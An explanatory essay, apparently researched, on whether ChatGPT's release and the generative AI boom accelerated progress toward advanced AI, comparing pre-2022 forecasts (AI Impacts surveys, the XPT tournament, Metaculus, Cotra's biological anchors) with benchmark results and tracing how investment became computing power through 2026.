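# Whether ChatGPT and the generative AI boom have brought advanced AI closer

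## What happened after November 2022 and what would count as a speed-up

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, software that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word and can therefore write, translate, summarise and produce computer code. Since the release, use of such systems, the revenue of the companies that sell them and the construction of data centres to run them have all risen steeply. This rise is the generative AI boom ("generative" because the models produce text, images or code).

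The money and attention that followed ChatGPT's release may have brought advanced AI closer, but the size of the boom does not show whether they did. Some of the progress that the public first saw after ChatGPT came from work that OpenAI had finished earlier.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3 could do tasks OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do, after a few examples or none. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-3's predecessor, which was over 100 times smaller, mostly could not. When announcing its first developer conference, OpenAI (2023) recalled that it began giving outside programmers access to its models in 2020, so the technology was on sale more than two years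 before most people heard of it.

GPT-3 was awkward to use, however, because it continued a text and did not necessarily do what the user wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several of the model's outputs by quality, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce outputs that score higher. Human raters preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

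OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same process, with conversations added to the training data. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT and said the underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) reported that the company had not announced that series before. The main things new to the public were a free web page and a dialogue format. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

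Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to attract many users. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes an account of a staff betting pool in which the highest guess for first-week users was 100,000. OpenAI's executives soon said it had reached one million within five days.

ChatGPT's famous early user figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, traced the figure of one million users to a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw no strong reason to doubt it. The figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023 has weaker support. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported it for Reuters as an estimate by the bank UBS, based on data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All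 Time, UBS Says*, gave the figure from the bank's note as 123 million. An article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted objected that the estimate came from website visits, while the TikTok and Instagram figures beside it counted monthly active users. Similarweb published its numbers, in Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, with a notice that its data include estimations and extrapolations.

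Willison put more trust in a *New York Times* report, based on two people with knowledge of the matter, that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and roughly five million visits a day. The user count is less than a third of the UBS estimate. By either estimate, ChatGPT's growth was not an all-time record, since Korzekwa found that the game Pokémon GO had spread faster. The company's first comparable count came on 6 November 2023, when Altman announced 100 million weekly users, according to Brady's *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps* (2023). By autumn 2026 OpenAI's figure was 1.2 billion a week, according to *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园.

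Rivals and backers reacted within weeks. According to Quartz (2025), Google declared an internal "code red" and hurried out its own chatbot, Bard. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, which Quartz puts at $10 billion and Hu described as a mixture of cash and cloud computing. The investment enlarged an arrangement that predated ChatGPT, as Microsoft already backed OpenAI, which had trained GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's machines.

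### Training, compute and benchmarks

Training sets a model's parameters. It usually has two stages. In pre-training, the longer stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning, which is shorter, then shapes how the model responds. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody asks it something.

Both need compute, meaning calculations on specialised chips. The unit for training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for models of this kind is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A company pays for a training run once, but its inference bill grows with every user, so ChatGPT's popularity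 was imposing substantial computing costs on OpenAI, as Hu reported in early 2023.

Models can improve through better methods as well as more chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a given result takes because methods have improved. If a new method reaches the old score with a third of the calculations, efficiency has tripled. If the developer also uses four times as much compute, effective compute, which is the product of the two, has increased twelvefold. The small InstructGPT model shows how much a method can matter. It beat a model more than 100 times its size, but only in raters' preferences on the sort of requests that OpenAI's customers sent in, and it did not acquire everything that the larger model had learned.

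Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models. One of the best known, MMLU, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Developers also use exams written for humans. These produce vivid results, but a known weakness is that the questions may already be in the training text.

### The model that was already finished

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, on the version that handles images, also dates the end of GPT-4's training to 2022. In the launch post for GPT-4, OpenAI said it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and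 designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, with GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the system.

OpenAI did keep tuning GPT-4 after August 2022, and it used data from ChatGPT to reduce the model's false statements. On the company's internal tests, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding one broad class of them. The public version could also handle longer text and solve problems better than the versions given to outside testers. ChatGPT's release may therefore have made GPT-4 somewhat more dependable. But OpenAI believed that the model's capabilities came mainly from pre-training, and that RLHF did not improve its exam results. The boom began in December 2022, so it cannot have caused the capabilities the model already had in August.

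GPT-4 also shows that a developer has a capability before the public gets it, in this case about seven months before. A company that shortens its testing to beat a rival to market releases the capability sooner but does not develop it any sooner.

### What maturation means

AI maturation is progress towards broad, reliable capability. Breadth is the range of work a system can do, and reliability is whether people can depend on the result. A model can improve a lot in one and only a little in the other. GPT-4 was a large step in breadth, but OpenAI cautioned at its launch that it "is not fully reliable", since it invented facts and made reasoning errors.

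Adoption is separate from capability. In the last week of November 2022, the capability of OpenAI's models hardly changed, while the number of people using ChatGPT went from none to perhaps a million within days. In August 2022, by contrast, a much stronger model had come into existence, but the public did not have it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the chatbot by July 2025, and that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. These facts are important for understanding society, but they would look much the same if the models had stopped improving for a year and people had kept discovering them.

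Revenue is no better a measure of capability, because it depends on prices, marketing and what customers will put up with. Share prices can even fall in response to technical progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that matched OpenAI's at what it claimed was a fraction of the cost, and shares of the chip maker Nvidia plunged, as Quartz recounts. If the claim was even roughly true, the models were an advance in algorithmic efficiency, but investors treated them as bad news for Nvidia.

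### Three comparisons

People who say that the boom has sped AI up may be making any of three comparisons.

People who say AI has sped up may be comparing events with forecasts recorded before 30 November 2022. By that measure, a capability that arrived in 2025 came early if forecasters had expected it in 2030. This comparison tests the forecasters, who may have misjudged a trend that was already under way.

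People who claim a speed-up may be comparing the pace of progress before ChatGPT's release with the pace after it. This comparison requires a consistent measure of progress over time, but not a forecast. However, a change of pace can have many causes, and the timing of progress is easy to get wrong. Sorting models by public release date places GPT-4 after ChatGPT, though OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out.

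Or they may be comparing the actual world with a counterfactual one without the boom. Only this comparison shows how much earlier a capability arrives because of the boom. No data can exist for the counterfactual world, so every answer is an estimate that depends on a model of how events would have unfolded.

A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a system counts as capable when it scores 100 on some test, and the best score at the end of 2022 is 40. Scores rose by 6 points a year over the previous three years, and forecasters expected that to slow to 5. But laboratories had already found a better method and paid for the computers to use it, so the score would now climb by 10 points a year even without a boom. When a boom comes, the money goes to advertising and serving customers, so the score still climbs by 10 points a year.

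| Comparison | Figures in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events against baseline forecasts | Score of 100 at the end of 2028; forecast, end of 2034 | Six years early |
| Pace before against pace after | 6 points a year, then 10 | Two-thirds faster |
| Actual world against counterfactual | End of 2028 in both | No time gained |

In that case, the forecasters were badly wrong and progress did accelerate, but the boom contributed nothing. The boom could also speed up progress even though the capability arrives later than forecast. For example, if the boom raises the pace to 12 points a year, the score reaches 100 at the end of 2027. If the forecasters were enthusiasts who expected this in 2026, their forecast is a year too early, but the boom has still brought the capability forward by a year.

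### The release, the boom and the shape of the gain

A counterfactual without the boom removes years of extra money, staff and construction, whereas one without ChatGPT's release may only delay them, if another chatbot would have set off the same reaction a little later.

Some evidence supports the postponement view. On Willison's reading of the *New York Times* report, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, which suggests that it thought rivals were close. The tuning method was also public. On the other hand, OpenAI's own staff guessed that ChatGPT would get at most 100,000 users, so they did not foresee the demand. Rivals may not have foreseen it either, and may have felt no hurry. I would not expect anyone to estimate the delay more precisely than some months to a couple of years from this evidence alone.

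OpenAI thought that how it released a model could matter. Before launching GPT-4, it recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how different launch plans would affect what it called acceleration risk, which included advanced AI arriving sooner and a race that lowers safety standards. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months and publicizing it more quietly would each reduce this risk. The GPT-4 system card doesn't report how large they expected these effects to be. ChatGPT had launched with very little publicity, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity when anyone can easily try a new capability.

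A speed-up can be a one-time gain or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If the boom lets a laboratory build one data centre six months sooner and progress then continues at its old pace, every later capability arrives six months early. If the boom instead permanently raises the rate of progress by a fraction *k*, a capability that would have taken *T* years takes *T*/(1 + *k*), which saves *Tk*/(1 + *k*) years. With *k* at 25%, a capability that was five years away arrives one year early, and one that was twenty years away arrives four years early.

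A single six-month shift and a 25% faster pace look alike at first. At the faster pace, a capability that was two and a half years away arrives in two years, six months early, as it would with the single shift. Someone who measured that gain correctly two years into the boom still could not tell from it whether distant capabilities would come six months early or several years early.

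## What forecasters expected before the release, and what happened

In the summer of 2022, while OpenAI was completing GPT-4, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. Other groups also recorded forecasts before the end of November 2022, and progress has since outpaced most of their predictions for AI benchmarks. The boom cannot explain all of these misses, because one of the largest came in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release.

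### Dates for human-level AI

For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied between 12 June and 3 August 2022. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to judge whether such machines were feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted them, and to assume that no major disruption would interrupt scientific work.

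Some respondents gave the probability of this event by certain years, and others gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged probability passed 50% in 2059. In the 2016 edition it had done so in 2061, so the expected date had hardly moved in six years, although the wait had shortened from 45 years to 37.

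The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Some were specialists in a particular risk, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. To make a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) answerable, the organisers asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' probabilities as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI specialists gave 9% by 2030 and 46% by 2050, but only five of them answered.

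Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions, had much earlier dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that on 31 October 2022 the Metaculus median was 2028 for "weakly general AI" and 2040 for a stricter version. The weaker version requires a single system that can pass a set of tests, including a typed conversation and an old video game. The stricter version has harder tests, including having a robot assemble a model car.

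Ajeya Cotra's forecast is the most explicit about money. Cotra, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report in 2020 on when "transformative AI" would arrive. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

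Cotra used estimates of how much computation a human brain performs to guess how large a model would have to be. She then estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model, based on research on how models improve with size and data. Finally, she forecast when a developer could afford that training, which depends on the price of compute, algorithmic efficiency and the most anyone will spend on one training run.

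Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and that both the FLOP a dollar buys and algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double at the same pace, up to a ceiling that *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives as 1% of GDP. While all three trends hold, the biggest spender's effective compute grows eightfold every two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

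| Forecaster | Recorded | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | 31 October 2022 | One system passes a set of tests | 50% by 2028 |
| Metaculus users | 31 October 2022 | One system passes harder tests, some with a robot | 50% by 2040 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2040 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Economic growth becomes ten times faster | 50% by 2052 |
| Researchers in the AI Impacts survey | June–August 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2059 |
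| Tournament superforecasters | By October 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050 |

The dates span decades partly because the forecasts are about different events. A system could pass the weaker Metaculus tests without visibly affecting economic growth, and Bostrom could announce AGI while there was still plenty of work for human plumbers. None of the dates has arrived yet, so we can check only the shorter-range predictions that some of the same people made alongside these forecasts.

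### How the tournament's forecasts fared

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

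| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

When an outcome that someone gave a 20% chance happens, that doesn't show the forecast was bad, since such outcomes should happen one time in five. The Olympiad result is stronger evidence of error, because the superforecasters gave it less than one chance in forty. Still, the table is better evidence of one large error than of four separate ones, because all four questions were about closely related systems and a single mistaken belief about the pace of progress could explain every miss.

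The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general either, so their errors about AI had a cause specific to AI. They were far too optimistic about green technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes, respectively.

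Forecasts of broader skills had more mixed results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades the milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, while warning that judging when AI first achieved something is hard and subjective. AI could sort unfamiliar objects into classes in 2021, about half a year after the median forecast. Researchers had expected AI to provide telephone banking as well as a human by 2022, but in the article's assessment it had not yet done so. Progress most clearly outpaced forecasts on tasks that could be scored, which leaves AI's reliability in ordinary work much less well tested.

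### Forecasters were behind before ChatGPT

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, has the best record of when AI progress began to surprise forecasters. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt compared the forecasts with the results each summer. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) covers the second comparison and looks back on the first.

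The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. Results published on 30 June 2022 showed that a model called Minerva had scored 50.3%, nearly what the forecasters expected in 2025.

The MMLU score was also well above the forecast, at 67.5% against 57.1%. Both results fell outside the range to which forecasters had given a 90% probability. The video recognition score was slightly above the forecast, at 75.3% against 73.0%. The fourth benchmark tests robustness, which is closer to dependability than what the other three measure. It measures whether a model still recognises images that somebody has altered to fool it, and the best score was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

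The forecasters had some excuses. The prize money came to roughly $80 per person for each benchmark, spread over four years, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. The timing also made progress look faster, since a delay of one day would have kept Minerva out of the 2022 results. But Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, whose members didn't use that software. They saw only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even in 2026.

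After Minerva, Steinhardt registered predictions of his own for June 2023. The MATH record was then 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was at the 66th, so progress was slightly slower than he had expected on MATH and slightly faster on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. The first seven months after ChatGPT's release were therefore not very surprising to people who had taken in the results of early 2022, at least on these two benchmarks. Hypermind's forecasters did worse, and the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

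Even the June 2023 scores owed little to the boom. GPT-4, whose training had ended in August 2022, set the MMLU record, and researchers set the MATH record by fine-tuning it. A laboratory had already measured GPT-4's MMLU score while forecasters were still trying to predict it. One person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament commented under Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result "many months before the public".

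The tournament's superforecasters started with lower forecasts. In the first round, around July 2022, they gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved. They raised their forecasts in the second round, but Steinhardt still judged them too pessimistic and thought the AI experts' forecasts looked better.

All this weakens the case that the boom caused AI progress to beat the forecasts. Forecasters who underestimated the trend in 2022 would have kept being surprised in 2024 and 2025 even without extra spending. The boom may still explain part of the later misses, because by then its money had had time to take effect and measured progress had sped up. But the tournament's scores are not enough to distinguish the boom's contribution from the forecasters' initial error.

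### Why timelines shortened before the release

Long-range forecasts were also changing before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers from 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Respondents gave even odds that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. The team suggested that recent advances in language processing might explain the change, though AI Impacts cautions that the 2019 survey reworded many questions.

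Cotra's August 2022 update is more informative because she gives her reasons, roughly in order of importance. She put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier she had given only 15% for 2036. Several of her reasons for the change have nothing to do with new achievements.

The first reason on Cotra's list is that she lowered the bar for the AI she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, since much faster AI research would soon produce systems that could automate the rest of science. She had also come to think that the first such systems would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which reduced the amount of training computation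 they would need. Both changes would make her forecast date earlier even if AI had not improved in the meantime.

Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. At her assumed rate of improvement, that equals about eight years of falling prices. Because the correction applies to her starting point, it is not evidence of acceleration.

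Other items on the list do concern events. Deep learning, the technique behind all these models, had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra was unsure how much weight to give the benchmarks. She also admitted to feeling social pressure in both directions. A large change of mind might make her earlier view look unreasonable, but most people around her already expected AI soon.

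One of her reasons pointed the other way. She was surprised that companies had not tried harder to sell language models, and took this as slight evidence that the models were less impressive than they seemed or harder to make economically valuable. ChatGPT removed much of that doubt within months. After the release, anyone who had shared it had good reason to expect advanced AI sooner than before, even if the models had not changed.

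### Forecasts with a boom already in them

Three months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra replied to a reader of the same post that "right now we're in an AI boom", meaning that spending on training large models was rising rapidly. Her 2020 report had assumed such an increase, and Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits the report with predicting the boom. Without the extra money, her model would have given a later date for transformative AI. So even if transformative AI arrived exactly on her original schedule, that money might have brought it forward by many years.

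The tournament's superforecasters expected far less spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by about 2024 was $35 million, compared with Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* found their spending forecasts for 2024 and 2030 so far off that it disregarded what they implied about later spending limits. Part of the error was again in estimating spending at the time. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out that it was unclear in October 2022 how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4.

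*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' median forecasts into Cotra's model. The median date for transformative AI becomes about 2090, whereas Cotra's 2020 estimate was around 2050. Most of the gap arises because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly and compute prices to fall more slowly. They expected prices to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra had assumed every 2.5.

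The forty-year gap shows how sensitive one model is to spending and prices. It does not measure the time the boom has saved, because the superforecasters were trying to predict the actual world, not one without ChatGPT, and they got its spending wrong. The result also depends on Cotra's premise that enough compute will produce transformative AI at all.

AI Impacts asked its respondents more directly about causes. Their median estimates were that AI research would have made 35% less progress over the previous decade with half as much funding, 25% less with half as many researchers, and 60% less if hardware costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold. These are guesses about the decade before the boom, and we cannot simply reverse them to estimate the effect of doubling funding. But they show that researchers who expected human-level AI only around 2059 still thought money mattered a good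 deal.

### What forecasters have said since

Grace's team repeated its survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 respondents, and the aggregate date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. This was about twelve years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey, a little over a year before. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved only two years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and very likely influenced the forecasts. The team also drew on a wider set of conferences in 2023, so the respondents were not quite the same group.

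The twelve-year shift is a change in what researchers believed, and a product launch can change beliefs without changing the pace of research. If researchers had seen GPT-4 when OpenAI finished training it, their forecasts might have shifted by some of those twelve years before the boom started.

Samotsvety put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31% on 21 January 2023, less than eight weeks after the release. The tournament's superforecasters had given 1% the previous October. The gap mostly reflects differences in who answered and what they were asked, rather than a change in expectations. Samotsvety's members had a special interest in AI, and the tournament question, unlike theirs, required forecasters to predict Nick Bostrom's opinion.

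Forecast dates have since moved in both directions. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, during the largest wave of investment so far. Anyone who treats every shift to an earlier date as evidence that the boom is bringing AI closer would, by the same reasoning, have to treat this shift as evidence that the boom had begun to delay it. The median can also move for practical reasons, because the question requires one system to pass several specific tests that somebody has to arrange.

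Many experts still expect advanced AI to be decades away. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to track such opinions over time. Its members have far more evidence than the tournament's participants had in 2022, but it is not clear whose long-range views deserve the most trust. The institute found essentially no correlation between participants' beliefs about risks up to 2100 and their accuracy on the tournament's settled questions, which covered the three years after the 2022 forecasts.

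### How the wording moves the date

In its surveys, AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, which is much the same question as when they will be able to do every task. In 2023 the aggregate date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The 69-year gap between the answers about tasks and occupations seems inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Respondents may have thought of an occupation as including everything a nurse or judge does that nobody writes down, and of a task as something small and well defined. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answer several times as much as the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did. The headline figure of 2059 from 2022 uses only the task question, and AI Impacts says an estimate from the whole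 survey would probably be later.

Similar inconsistencies appear elsewhere in the 2022 answers. One group of respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, although this narrower event cannot be more likely. AI Impacts says this could be due to random differences between the groups or the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one.

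The best evidence of change comes from asking the same people the same question at different times. AI Impacts made some such comparisons possible in 2022 by contacting everyone who had answered the 2016 or 2019 surveys and repeating the questions they had received. Comparisons across surveys are much weaker evidence. Cotra's 2052 and the 2023 survey's 2047, for example, are forecasts of different events from different kinds of respondent, and the five-year difference between them is far smaller than the effect of replacing "task" with "occupation" in the question.

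## How sales and investment became computing power

The tournament's superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of about 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI alone spent around $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released, and about $5 billion on computing power for research and development (R&D) as a whole. Money on this scale comes from customers and investors, and turning it into working chips takes anywhere from a few weeks to several years.

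### From a user to a working chip

AI companies earn revenue from new demand almost at once because they bill subscribers monthly and charge business customers for what they use. Anthropic, which sells its Claude models mainly to businesses, is an extreme case. Its annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

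Investors pay for expected sales, so their money can arrive before the revenue does. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Its revenue from 2023 to that date totals only about $21 billion, based on figures in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so investors must have supplied most of the cash.

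OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which buy the chips and run the data centres. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost of a data centre at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt (GW) of power. OpenAI's capacity grew by 1.3 GW in 2025, which at that price would have cost its cloud providers $33 billion to $39 billion. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, according to press reports. The cloud companies pay first and recover the money over the length of the contract, so a chatbot company's growth increases their capital expenditure.

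A contract provides computing power sooner if the data centre already exists. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of its sister site. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for comparing such sites. Its chips were already running, so Anthropic did not have to wait for construction, but the deal did not add to the world's computing power. Anthropic's April 2026 contracts with Amazon and Google add capacity over several years.

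| Step | Delay | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Use becomes revenue | Up to a month | Monthly subscriptions |
| Investors respond to demand | Weeks to months | Microsoft's further investment in OpenAI, under two months after ChatGPT's release |
| A contract yields computing power | Short in a running data centre, up to years in a new one | Anthropic's Colossus 1 deal and its April 2026 contracts |
| Cloud companies buy more chips | Within a year | Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023 |
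| New chips start work | Three to six months, lately only weeks | CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, took about three months in early 2025 |
| A large new site reaches its planned size | About three years | Meta's Hyperion had no working chips in December 2024; Epoch AI expects 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028 |
| Chips produce a released model | Months of training, then testing | OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training ended |

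A cloud company with space in an existing building could therefore turn money from early 2023 into working chips by the end of that year. The largest AI sites came later, with Colossus 1 reaching 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. Training and testing a model take months more, so the boom is unlikely to have enlarged any model released before 2024.

### Spending, revenue and clusters since 2021

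The table below puts the money beside the machines. The figures for computing power are in H100 equivalents.

| Year | Cloud companies' capital expenditure | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's computing power at year-end | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Under 9% of revenue | – | – | – |
| 2022 | About $51 billion in the third quarter | – | – | – |
| 2023 | About $170 billion | Under $0.1 billion | 103,000 | – |
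| 2024 | About $250 billion | $0.39 billion | 386,000 | 100,000 (September) |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | $4.59 billion | 1.74 million | 470,000 (December) |
| 2026 | Over $515 billion by September | $33.24 billion by September | – | 760,000 (May) |

The spending column covers different companies in different years, so only its large changes are meaningful. The first two rows use data from Synergy Research Group, which tracks a wide range of large cloud operators. Its *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* gives the 2021 share of revenue, which later rose to over 16%. Its *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* puts quarterly spending at $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That was almost 180% more than three years earlier, which implies about $51 billion just before ChatGPT's release.

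The 2023 figure follows from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew 70% a year, to nearly $500 billion in 2025. The later rows leave out Oracle. *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026) gives the 2025 total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

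Cloud companies were investing heavily before ChatGPT, so rising investment alone does not prove that the boom changed their behaviour. Amazon's cloud division offers better evidence because it has reported both its revenue and its investment for years. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* shows that the division's capital expenditure fell gradually as a share of revenue from 2015 to 2023, then jumped to over 75%.

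Anthropic's figures come from its application to sell shares to the public. Its revenue grew 1,089% in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Quarterly revenue then rose from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then $17.0 billion over the first three quarters of 2026. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Nolan (2026) also reported a slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The 2026 figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Anthropic cautions on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information is incomplete and may change.

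Epoch AI found recent revenue data scarcer for OpenAI, so the table tracks its computing power instead. OpenAI has disclosed that the power capacity of its data centres grew from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW over the course of 2024, then to 1.9 GW over 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses these figures to estimate the number of chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million for the end of 2025. The press reported that OpenAI spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, but the company has not confirmed this in published accounts. Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

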